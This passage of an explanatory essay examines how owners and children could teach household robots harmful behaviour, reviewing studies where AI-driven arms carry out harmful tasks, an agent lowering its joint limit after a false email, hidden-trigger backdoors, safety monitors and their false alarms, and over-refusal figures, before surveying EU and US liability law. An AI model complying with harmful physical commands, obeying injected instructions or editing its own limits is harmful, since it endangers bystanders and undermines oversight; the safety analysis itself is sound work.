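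The same happened on a real robot arm. After training only on safe tasks, the model π0 succeeded in 46 per cent of safe trials and completed the harmful task in 39.6 per cent of dangerous ones. When the task was to hand something to a baby (represented by a soft mannequin), it completed the safe version 89 per cent of the time and the dangerous version 82 per cent. So an owner who teaches only safe tasks may still have a robot that can do harm on request.

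The robot models learned to carry out tasks without learning to judge whether they were safe. This differs from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues measured, because the experiment doesn't show that the robot models refused anything to begin with. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that training on actions may suppress or bypass what the underlying model has learned about danger, which would be closer to Qi's finding.

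They also tried adding an equal number of refusals to the training data. In these examples the robot starts the task, approaches the objects and then returns to its resting position. On the real arm, harmful completions fell from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent, while success at the safe tasks stayed about the same. In simulation the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs of safe and dangerous tasks that look alike, such as hand-overs to a baby.

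That is an impressive result for a robot as it leaves the factory. But the refusals are again stored in the model's weights, and evidence from chatbots suggests that an owner's later teaching could gradually remove them.

### Whether current models would object to a prank

A robot can also run on a general-purpose model, which has had extensive safety training in text. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested whether that training carries over to movement. They gave seven recent models five harmful tasks, including stabbing a baby doll, putting a screwdriver into a toaster and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. When a user asked for written instructions, the models refused 73 per cent of the time. When the models controlled a simulated robot's grippers directly, they refused 19 per cent of the time. Six of the models were also tested on a real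 two-armed robot, and they refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials.

Stabbing the doll is the closest of these tasks to a prank. The models refused it in 70 of 118 real trials. Of the 69 refusals that came before the robot moved, 35 were because the doll might be a real infant, and only 22 were because of what stabbing a doll represents. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request to stab the doll but never refused on the real robot. In three of its attempts, it recognised the doll and went ahead. Sun and colleagues used one wording per task, and they suspect that models refuse more when they detect a test, so refusals could be rarer in a home.

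In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) connected a real robot arm to a coding agent, a program that writes and runs its own code, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as its model. They gave the agent five harmful tasks, all crude pranks, and ran each once. The agent completed all five without refusing. It drew a Nazi flag, an obscene figure and a line of profanity on a whiteboard, rubbed a bare memory module with a wet tissue, and tipped a cup of water over another.

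The account of the water task is inconsistent. The main text describes an order to carry the cup past the electronics, but a caption describes an order to pour the liquid onto them. It is therefore unclear whether the agent overlooked a danger in the scene or obeyed an openly destructive command. The three drawings do not have this ambiguity.

One trial per task is too few to establish a rate. In simulation, though, Sun and Zhang tested three models on 36 tasks and recorded no refusals. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting increased how often it reached the harmful result from 72 to 94 per cent of cases, but did not make it more likely to refuse.

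These were all commands. Nobody taught the arm a behavior to repeat later, such as drawing genitals whenever a grandparent visits. But a model that draws them on request, without comment, seems unlikely to refuse to learn when to draw them. A household that relies on the robot to refuse such a lesson probably has no safeguard against it.

### A layer the owner can't edit

Colledanchise proposes giving protective behaviours priority over everything the user can change. In his example, the top behaviour stops the robot when it overheats, the next sends it to recharge, and the user's tasks come last. A higher behaviour takes over whenever its condition holds, regardless of what the robot has learned. Users should not be able to modify the protective behaviours, or even see them. The designer must also ensure that the robot can interrupt a user's task safely, since simply stopping would be a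 bad response for a robot that is holding up a patient.

For the kitchen arm, the top layer might halt any movement that brings a blade too close to a hand. How early it must act depends on the arm's speed v, the delay t before it reacts and the rate a at which it can brake:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second stops in about 8 centimetres if it starts braking after 0.2 seconds and slows at 1 metre per second squared. At 1 metre per second, the same arm needs 70 centimetres. A speed limit therefore makes the other rules in the layer much easier to enforce.

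The layer would stop the girl's hand-over whether she, her father or a hidden trigger caused it. It would fail if the camera missed the blade, and a rule about blades wouldn't cover boiling water. Colledanchise proposes the layer but reports no results from a robot that people tried to mislead, so the evidence for it is mostly the logic of the design.

The owner must also be unable to change the layer in practice. In one of Sun and Zhang's scenarios, an email falsely states that a joint can turn only 40 degrees, and the agent lowers the limit in the robot's configuration file from 320 degrees. This change only makes the arm less useful, but an agent that can lower a limit can presumably raise one too. A limit meant to bind the owner should be stored in a part of the robot that neither the agent nor the training program can change.

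Force limits work best against blunt impacts. A robot arm limited to 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, gives a firm poke when it pushes with a square centimetre of rounded plastic. The same force on a scissor point with an area of a tenth of a square millimetre produces a thousand times the pressure. A maker could set the limit low enough to make scissors safe, but the arm might then be unable to open a drawer.

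A robot can do many kinds of harm without moving fast or using much force. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control an SO-101, the hobby arm described earlier, through software that cut off movements that were too fast or out of bounds. He asked the model to put vitamins in a children's snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's plate and a knife in a toy basket. The model tried in all 15 trials and succeeded in four, at a quarter of full speed. The other 11 failed because the arm handled the objects badly, not because of the speed or workspace limits.

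### Checking a plan before the robot moves

Grover's program let the model give up only if a goal was impossible, and had no step for checking whether the goal was acceptable. The possible harm was mentioned in 3 of 464 calls to the model during the trials. Most of the cautions in the model's output were about the arm's movements, such as not dragging the blade.

He then tried a simple check in which the program, before the first movement, would show the same model the camera pictures and ask whether it would carry out the instruction. The model declined all 15 harmful instructions and none of the 15 harmless ones. This fits the suggestion that a model can still recognise a danger that it ignores while acting. However, Grover ran the check on recorded pictures rather than in a live program, and tested only one model on dangers that were obvious from the wording. With only 15 harmless instructions,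 the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20 per cent.

Longer plans are harder to judge because the harm may be spread over many steps. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 malicious behaviours and inserted them into ordinary household plans. Fifty were direct, such as putting paper on a stove and switching it on. The other 41 took more steps, such as pouring detergent into a glass and later emptying the glass into a coffee maker. The PROTEA program removes irrelevant objects from the description of the home, then has a language model judge one action at a time while keeping a record of what has changed.

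Checking plans one step at a time helped some models and hurt others. Phi-4 caught about 51 per cent of the harmful plans without step-by-step checking, and substantially more with it. Grok-3-mini already caught about 95 per cent by reading the whole plan at once. When it judged each step separately, it raised so many false alarms that the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 93 to 69 per cent. The stricter models flagged actions such as switching on a light for a second time. Altaweel and colleagues also ran a plan on a real robot, but the robot threw medicine in the bin, so the demonstration illustrates the danger without showing that the defence works.

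Chen and colleagues tested another kind of check, in which a separate model monitors the scene and can freeze the robot. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards, such as throwing away a ring. On average it caught 77 per cent of the dangerous cases and stopped 10 per cent of the safe ones. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, the check would raise about 130 false alarms for every real one, and a family would probably switch it off within a week.

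All these checks examine what someone has asked for or what the robot plans to do, so they can miss harmful teaching that changes only how the robot carries out the plan. When the father asks for the scissors, the plan to hand them over is the same whichever way the blades point. To catch what his daughter taught, the robot would have to use its learned policy to predict the path of the blades, then check that path before moving.

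### Controlling which lessons count

A maker can also lock certain skills so that an owner's examples can't change them. If handing over sharp objects is locked, neither the girl's 20 episodes nor her father's clumsy ones have any effect. The reported block on cooking with NEO goes further and removes the activity altogether.

A user can get around a lock that defines the skill too narrowly. The girl could teach a new skill called "give toy" with the scissors already in the gripper. The real-arm trials in *HazardArena* suggest this could easily work, since a robot that had learned only safe hand-overs to a baby also performed dangerous ones. A useful lock would have to cover objects and recipients as well as movements.

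Parents could also require an adult to approve anything a child teaches. This would stop the scissors lesson if the adult watched it. It wouldn't stop an adult prankster or a child who borrows a parent's phone to approve the lesson, and a parent who has approved 40 harmless lessons may not look closely at the next one.

Software could pick out the lessons that most need review. Qi and colleagues tested this on their training examples. OpenAI's standard filter flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests, while GPT-4, using a detailed policy, gave all 100 examples the worst score. But neither flagged the ten examples of the obedient character, which did nearly as much damage. A parent would probably approve them too, because obedience seems like a good trait in a robot.

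A new skill could go through a trial period in which the robot moves slowly, uses blunt objects and works only with an adult in the room. If it performs the skill 30 times without a dangerous movement, the true rate of dangerous movements could still be nearly 10 per cent, because a robot with a 9.5 per cent rate has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 30 clean runs (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that upper bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs. Few families would supervise that many trials of a skill such as using scissors, but a maker could run them in simulation.

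A robot can also pass its trial because it is clumsy. In simulation, π0 completed the harm in 33 per cent of the dangerous *HazardArena* tasks but reached the point just before it in 61 per cent. Dropped objects and bad aim caused some of the difference. Testers who counted only completed accidents would mistake this clumsiness for caution, and the next software update might improve the robot's grip. They should therefore count near misses too.

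The other weakness is that harmful training can stay hidden until someone uses a trigger. Qi's group trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary refusals and on harmful examples that contained three "magic words". The model gave the worst kind of answer to 63.3 per cent of requests with the magic words and 4.2 per cent without them, so it would have looked fairly safe in a trial that didn't include them.

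If a bad lesson gets through anyway, the family can delete the bad episodes and go back to an older copy of the policy. Unlike correction, rollback doesn't require the family to find the right counter-lesson. Schreiber and Goldstein provide some support for rollback, again from text models. In five of the seven cases where bad training had spread, they found an earlier copy that had no significant misalignment and had already learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task.

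It can be hard to know which saved copy is clean. If the robot saves one every night and the bad behaviour appears reliably, the family can test the middle copy to see which half of the range contains the change, then repeat the test on that half. With 30 copies, five rounds are enough to find the night the behaviour appeared. Knowing the date also helps the family work out who was at home. If the behaviour needs an unknown trigger, every copy will pass and the search will fail.

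### Declining a lesson

A refusal is more useful when it comes with a reason. In 2015, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, then at Tufts University, described how a robot could explain why it is declining a command. Before acting, their robot checks in order that it knows how to do the task, that it is able to, that it can do it now, that the person has the authority to ask, and that the action would not break a rule. If a check fails, the robot gives that as its reason for refusing.

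In a well-known demonstration, a person tells a small humanoid robot standing near the edge of a table to walk forward. The robot refuses because there is nothing ahead to support it, but it walks once the person promises to catch it. In another exchange, it refuses to turn off its obstacle detection because the speaker lacks the authority to order this.

Explaining a refusal can help a person correct the robot, but it can also help someone deceive it. In the table example, the explanation let the person supply the missing fact, but a liar could have made the same promise and let the robot fall. Similarly, if the kitchen arm explains that it won't pass scissors blades first because someone might get hurt, the girl may falsely answer that her brother is wearing gloves.

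Briggs and Scheutz wrote about commands, and only some of their questions apply to lessons. Being unable to do something is a poor reason not to learn it. Authority and rules still matter, so a robot could accept a child's lesson about spoons but require an adult for knives. Lessons are harder to judge because a command concerns one action in a scene the robot can see, while a lesson may affect hundreds of later actions with different people in the room. The robot would have to consider what might go wrong in any later use of the skill.

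A guided movement also doesn't come with a sentence that the robot can evaluate, so the robot first has to work out what the movement would teach it. It could train a temporary copy of its policy, run the copy in simulation and measure where the blades end up. It could then tell the owner that it won't keep the lesson because the points stopped within 3 centimetres of a palm in all 20 simulated hand-overs. Grover's check might serve as a first step that takes less computation, if its question were changed to whether the robot should learn the movement. The changed check would be easy to test with recordings of good, clumsy and malicious lessons.

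### Harms that can't be measured in newtons

Engineers can measure speed, force and distance, so they can set limits and test whether a robot stays within them. Many pranks break none of these limits. For example, a boy could teach a humanoid to stand silently in his sister's doorway at night and lean forward when she wakes. The robot moves slowly, touches nobody and stays two metres from the bed. The same movement could be part of a game of hide-and-seek that she enjoys.

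Drawings raise the same problem, since the force on the pen is identical for a flower and a swastika. Putting an object in a bin is usually fine, but whether it is harmful depends partly on what the object means to somebody, which a camera can't see. The checks in *PROTEA* did worst with thrown-away keys, wallets and phones, and the separate judge in *HazardArena* missed every harm to property.

A maker can't write a reliable rule against frightening people, but it can write rules about things a robot can detect that often go with fright. The robot could stay out of bedrooms at night unless the person sleeping there has invited it. It could stop following anyone who tells it to stop. Most importantly, the person affected by the robot's behavior should be able to halt it, whoever owns it and whatever the owner has taught it. The sister knows she is frightened, so if she says "stop", the robot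 doesn't have to infer her fear. This rule fails when the victim is asleep, very young or too scared to speak, and a brother could abuse it by stopping every chore his sister gives the robot. Stopping unnecessarily usually does less harm than failing to stop when someone needs it to, provided that the robot can stop safely.

### The owner's side

Owners have good reasons to resent these restrictions. Many unusual lessons are legitimate, such as those taught by a man with one usable hand or an owner rehearsing a play, and adults who live alone may find a rude robot funny. A company that blocks such lessons is imposing its own idea of a normal household.

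Safety training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a model that refused 21 per cent of the harmless requests in a benchmark before safety training, 95 per cent after one kind of training and 64 per cent after another. A robot that refused so often would be nearly useless, and its owner would look for ways around its rules, including the ones that matter. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. In *HazardArena*, training with refusals almost eliminated the dangerous actions on the real arm and left average success at safe tasks unchanged.

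The strongest argument against locking the safety rules is that the robot is the owner's property. People may paint their own car an ugly colour or use their own hammer badly, so it seems odd that a robot they have paid for should overrule them. Owners also have reason to distrust the company. It could use a layer they can't edit to block independent repairs or a rival's software, and if the layer is also hidden from them, as Colledanchise recommends, they have no way to find out.

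But owning a robot gives a person little claim over what happens to others. The brother didn't buy the robot or agree to be handed a blade. That justifies a short list of fixed rules, limited to the physical safety of other people. Rules about taste, or about risks that a competent adult takes alone, can be defaults that the owner may change. A fixed rule about where the blade may point would still leave the man with one hand free to teach the height, side and speed of the hand-over.

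Companies can address the worry about hidden rules simply by publishing them. Secrecy might hide a few loopholes, but the children who met an angry Robovie found its blind spot within minutes, without any published rules to guide them. Publishing the rules would let owners see what they are buying and let outsiders check that "safety" doesn't include the company's commercial interests. It would also let the robot give an honest reason when it declines a lesson.

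None of this binds someone who builds an SO-101 arm and trains it at home, because they can delete any rule in the software. Fixed rules are still worth having on the arm, because a ten-year-old who wants to play a trick with the scissors may know how to record 20 episodes but not how to replace the program that controls the motors.

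## Who is responsible for what a robot was taught

Suppose a family in Germany buys a humanoid robot in March 2027. Over three afternoons, the twelve-year-old son teaches it to slide a foot forward when somebody walks past, and praises it whenever his sister stumbles. A week later, a visitor trips over the foot and breaks her wrist. The injury costs her €40,000 in treatment and lost wages. This case, like the one with the scissors, is invented, and no court seems to have decided a similar one, so lawyers would have to argue from rules written for other kinds of accidents.

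### The family

The visitor could sue the boy. Under the German Civil Code, children under seven are not liable for damage they cause, and older children are liable if they were mature enough to understand their responsibility. A twelve-year-old who rewarded the robot for making his sister stumble would find it hard to claim that he didn't understand. He probably has no money, though a German judgment can still be enforced against him when he is an adult.

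If a child teaches a robot to trip people and someone is hurt, German law presumes that his parents supervised him badly. They escape liability if they prove that they supervised him properly, or that the injury would have happened anyway. What counts as proper supervision depends on the child's age and what he has done before. Parents who had seen the robot trip their daughter and left it switched on would probably lose. French law is stricter, since parents can't escape liability by proving that they supervised the child well.

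Liability depends less on owning the robot than on knowing what it does. If a grandmother had bought it and lent it to the family, a German court would mainly ask whether she had been careless, for instance by ignoring an earlier fall. French law also makes whoever controls a thing liable for the damage it causes. With a taught robot, the parties could argue at length over whether the boy, his parents or the company that updates the software controlled it.

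### Should responsibility grow with training?

The law could instead treat the teacher as a separate kind of responsible person. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) proposed that liability should be proportional to the instructions a robot has received and to its autonomy, so that a trainer bears more responsibility the longer the robot's training and the greater its ability to learn. It also called for courts to distinguish between skills that come from training and skills the robot acquired by itself. For the time being, it said, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

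This resolution is not itself a law, but it asked the European Commission to propose legislation. Members of the European Parliament adopted it by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The liability directive that the European Union adopted in 2024 has no special rule for people who train robots.

Assigning responsibility by training time works badly in a family, though it is attractive for a professional who trains a care robot for months. Suppose the mother has spent 40 hours teaching the robot to lay the table and the boy spent ten minutes on the foot. He supplied 0.4 per cent of the training and all of the harmful part, but a rule based on time would put nearly all the responsibility on his mother. His share would be even smaller if he had taught the robot by speech, which takes only seconds.

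Linking responsibility to learning ability is also odd, because the maker decides how easily the robot learns. A maker who removed every limit on learning would increase the boy's share of the responsibility. The resolution also doesn't define "trainer". In NEO's Expert Mode, a 1X employee makes the movements, so the trainer would presumably be 1X, even when the owner chose the task.

The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a fund for uninsured damage. This would help the visitor more, because she could be paid before anyone had worked out who taught the robot what. Members also asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that are responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts opposed this in an open letter in 2018. That legal status would not help after the boy's prank, since a robot has no money to pay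 for damage unless someone provides it.

### The maker

The visitor's best claim is probably against the maker. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, she has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker is outside the Union, she can also claim from the importer.

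The directive covers products that companies first put on the EU market, or into service there, after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products, so a robot bought in November 2026 would normally fall under the old rules even if it tripped someone in 2029.

Learning might change that. Under recital 40, one of the introductory notes that help courts interpret the directive's articles, a product that changes substantially through continuous learning counts as newly put on the market when the change happens (Council of the European Union, 2024). A lawyer could therefore argue that a robot bought in November 2026 came under the new directive on the day it learned to trip people. The argument is untested, and it would depend on whether one trick is a substantial change.

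A robot, like any other product, is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 7 requires courts to consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to go on learning after sale. Under Recital 32, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm.

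The maker would reply that no reasonable person uses a robot to trip guests. Under the Commission's first draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, courts would have had to consider "use and misuse". The final article mentions only use. But the visitor would quote recital 31, under which foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", with the behaviour of children as an example. The maker would quote recital 46, which deals with obvious malfunctions and mentions "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour.

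The visitor seems to have the better argument, at least when the teacher is twelve. She only needs to claim that children predictably play tricks and that the robot had no effective limit on learning dangerous ones, not that the maker should have predicted this particular trick. The maker has a stronger case if the robot had good limits and the boy spent a month defeating them.

A maker can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11 removes this defence for defects caused by software that is still within the maker's control, which under recital 50 includes machine-learning algorithms. A maker who can still send the robot updates generally keeps control of its software. If the defect is the lack of a limit on learning, the defence fails anyway, because the defect was there when the robot left the factory.

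Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A company would struggle to use it for pranks, given what users did to Tay in 2016 and what children did to Robovie. A warning in the manual wouldn't help much either, because it can't make a defective product safe, and Article 15 prevents a company from excluding its liability to the victim by contract.

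Whether the boy's fault reduces the payment depends on who falls over the foot. Under Article 13, the maker's liability is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. If the visitor falls, the boy is a third party, so the maker of a defective robot owes her the full €40,000. National law may then let the maker recover some of it from the family.

If his mother breaks her wrist instead, a court may reduce or refuse her compensation, because the article also counts the fault of anyone for whom she is responsible. A court could likewise reduce the boy's own compensation if he tripped over the foot he had trained. His fault would not reduce his sister's compensation, because she isn't responsible for him.

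The boy doesn't count as a manufacturer under the directive either. A person who substantially modifies a product takes on a manufacturer's liability only if he then supplies it or puts it into service commercially. A shop that taught used robots new behaviours and resold them could be liable under this rule.

### The supplier of the learning software

The robot's maker may have bought the learning program from another company. Software counts as a product under the European Union's directive. The supplier of a defective component is liable if the maker built the component into the robot and it made the robot defective. The visitor can then claim the whole sum from either company.

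The supplier could argue that its program copied the demonstrations as intended, and that the robot's maker was supposed to add the limits. Article 11 protects a component supplier who proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the maker's instructions. The supplier would therefore have a strong defence if its contract with the maker described a program for factory arms and the maker put it in a family robot, but not if the supplier had advertised safe learning from children.

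Hobbyists are mostly not liable under the directive. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone who builds a robot arm for his own use counts as a manufacturer, but he is not liable if he proves that he never put the arm on the market or into commercial service. A guest cut by the arm would then have to sue him under ordinary national law.

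### Safety rules for machines that learn

While the liability directive applies after an accident, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets requirements that a machine must meet before its maker can sell it. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the corrected dates listed by IBF Solutions. The original text gave 14 January.

One of its requirements comes close to banning the lesson the boy taught. Annex III requires a machine's control system to prevent changes to its settings or rules, including those operators make during a learning phase, if the changes could lead to a hazardous situation. An operator is anyone who operates or adjusts the machine, which seems to include a child. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to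 correct the machine at all times.

This could decide the visitor's case. Under the liability directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the requirement on learning applies to the robot's ordinary lessons, she would only have to show that the robot accepted a hazardous lesson for the presumption to apply. The maker could try to rebut it, perhaps by arguing that the rule protects only the settings of safety functions, such as the emergency stop. The wording leaves some room for that argument.

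The maker might also argue that the robot is outside the regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the Union's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is probably such an appliance. It is less clear whether a humanoid that does the laundry and climbs stairs is one. The liability directive applies either way.

### Where the AI Act fits

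The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on the makers of high-risk systems. A family that uses a robot at home has no such duties. AI in a product is high-risk if product law requires an outside body to assess the product and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the machinery that needs an outside assessment, including safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour.

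A robot that uses such a component to decide when to stop near a person could therefore be high-risk. A robot with a fixed stopping rule and a teachable policy for chores probably isn't high-risk, even though the boy's lesson would change that policy.

The European Union changed the rules again in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI took machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Toys and radio equipment remain in the group covered directly, so a robot that is excluded from the Machinery Regulation as a household appliance might still come under the AI Act as a toy or radio equipment.

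A robot that reads faces to find out whether it has pleased its teacher might also fall under the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emotion recognition. Nobody seems to have tested this interpretation.

| Rules | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products first marketed after 8 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
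| AI Act, high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| New AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

For a high-risk robot, Article 9 of the AI Act requires the maker to assess risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, which should include children's pranks. Article 15 fits pranks less well. It requires makers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A robot that trips someone and takes a child's laughter as praise is in a feedback loop in the everyday sense, but a court may not call a trip a biased output.

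Article 15 also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, and it refers to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses. A boy who uses the normal teaching menu on the family account does not fit that description well. The Machinery Regulation's rule about operators applies more directly to what he teaches the robot.

### The same accident in the United States

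American law varies by state and might give the visitor less. Courts can hold even young children liable for deliberate acts. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), the Supreme Court of Washington held that a five-year-old who moved a chair just before a woman sat down could be liable if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where it had been. A boy who teaches a robot to trip whoever walks past knows much the same thing, that someone will walk past and be tripped, though he may not know who.

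Parents are generally not liable for harm their child causes just because they are the parents. They may be liable for careless supervision, especially if they knew the child did dangerous things. Many states also have statutes that make parents pay for a child's wilful damage, often only up to a fixed limit.

A common test of a maker's liability is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. A design claim can fail if a user changed the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court refused to hold a manufacturer liable for the design of a moulding machine after a customer cut a hole in its safety gate. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim about a forklift go ahead because its overhead guard was made to be removable. A teachable robot is more like the forklift, because the maker built it to be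 changed. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the court added that a manufacturer may have to warn about foreseeable modifications even when they defeat a design claim.

The boy's fault can also cost an American visitor money. Some states make each wrongdoer pay only their own share of the damages. If a jury put 75 per cent of the responsibility on the boy and 25 per cent on the maker, the maker would owe $10,000 of a $40,000 loss, and the visitor would have to get the rest from the twelve-year-old or his parents. Other states let her collect everything from the maker, as the European directive does.

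### A record of the lessons

In any of these systems, the visitor needs to show that the robot's movement was learned and not a stumble. The best evidence would be copies of the robot's policy from before and after the boy's lessons. Engineers could run each copy on the robot while people walk past it 50 times. If the robot never put its foot out with the older copy but did so 30 times with the newer one, the lessons almost certainly caused the change.

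To identify who taught the robot, a court would need a record of each lesson, including its time, the account used, the teaching method and any warning the teacher dismissed. If the teacher was a child, the record should also show whether the parents approved the lesson. Even then, the account name would only identify a phone, which someone else may have been using.

European law would preserve only part of this. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. Its makers must enable a log of interventions and safety-software versions, kept for five years, and a record of safety-related decisions by certain software, kept for one year. But both records exist only to show the authorities that the machine complies with the rules. The visitor has three years to sue under the liability directive, so the one-year record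 may be gone before she sues.

Once the claimant has made a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the maker refuses. If the case is too technical for the claimant to prove fully, the court can presume a defect that she shows to be likely. The order covers only evidence the maker has. If the teaching record is stored on the robot, it belongs to a family that may not be a party to the case, and national law decides whether they must hand it over. The parents may also want to delete the record, since it could show that their child is to blame.

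In the 2017 resolution, members of the European Parliament wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records every transaction and the logic behind it. Two paragraphs later, they called for special attention to robots that can send personal data out of private homes. These aims conflict because a complete record of how a child taught a robot would include the child's voice, face and jokes, as well as anyone else in the room. The record might cover years of the child's life, yet may never be needed to determine who was responsible for an accident.

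Privacy law pushes companies to keep less data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires them to limit what they collect and how long they keep it, and gives children particular protection, though it lets companies keep data they need for legal claims. In the United States, the federal children's privacy rule covers online services that collect data from children under 13, so it would protect this boy. It generally requires companies to get a parent's consent and bars them from keeping the data indefinitely.

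The court could answer most of its questions with a smaller record. The robot could store the path of its joints, the time, the account and the policy versions, and leave out pictures and sound unless somebody reports an injury. Each entry could include a short code, called a digital fingerprint, computed from the previous entry. If the maker held only the latest fingerprint, it couldn't read the lessons, but the court could tell if the parents had deleted one. The record would still not show who held the phone, and it would leave out the boy's laughter, which may be the best evidence of what he intended.

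### Blame

The law has to decide who pays, and it can make the maker pay without finding that anyone at the company did anything wrong, so being liable doesn't necessarily mean the maker deserves blame.

The argument for holding the maker responsible is that a company selling 10,000 teachable robots can be fairly sure that some children will misuse them, even if it can't know which ones. The company chose to sell the ability to learn and profits from it. It can also build limits into every robot, while a parent can only supervise their own child. On this view, a maker who sold the robot without reasonable limits put other people at risk of injury.

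The opposing view is that the boy is responsible. He arranged for a visitor to fall, which nobody at the company wanted. If a man trains his dog to bite the postman, people don't blame the breeder for selling a dog that can learn. It is also somewhat disrespectful to treat a twelve-year-old's choice as just a predictable event. He understood what he was doing, and he owes the visitor an apology that the company can't make for him.

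The comparison with the dog is weaker than it looks, because a robot's maker can often limit what it learns and a dog's breeder can't. The more basic mistake is to assume that blaming the maker makes the boy less to blame. He can be fully to blame for teaching the robot a cruel trick while the company is to blame for selling a robot that would learn it from anybody.

A useful test is to imagine a clumsy teacher in the boy's place. Suppose his father, while teaching the robot to kick a ball, had accidentally taught it to put its foot in people's way. If the robot would have learned that just as readily, the boy's bad intentions don't excuse the maker's failure to prevent it. If the robot would have caught the father's mistake, and the boy got past the same check by lying to the robot, much more of the blame is his. If the boy had taught it only to stand silently in his sister's doorway at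 night, hardly any check would have recognised the harm, and it is difficult to see what the maker should have done differently.
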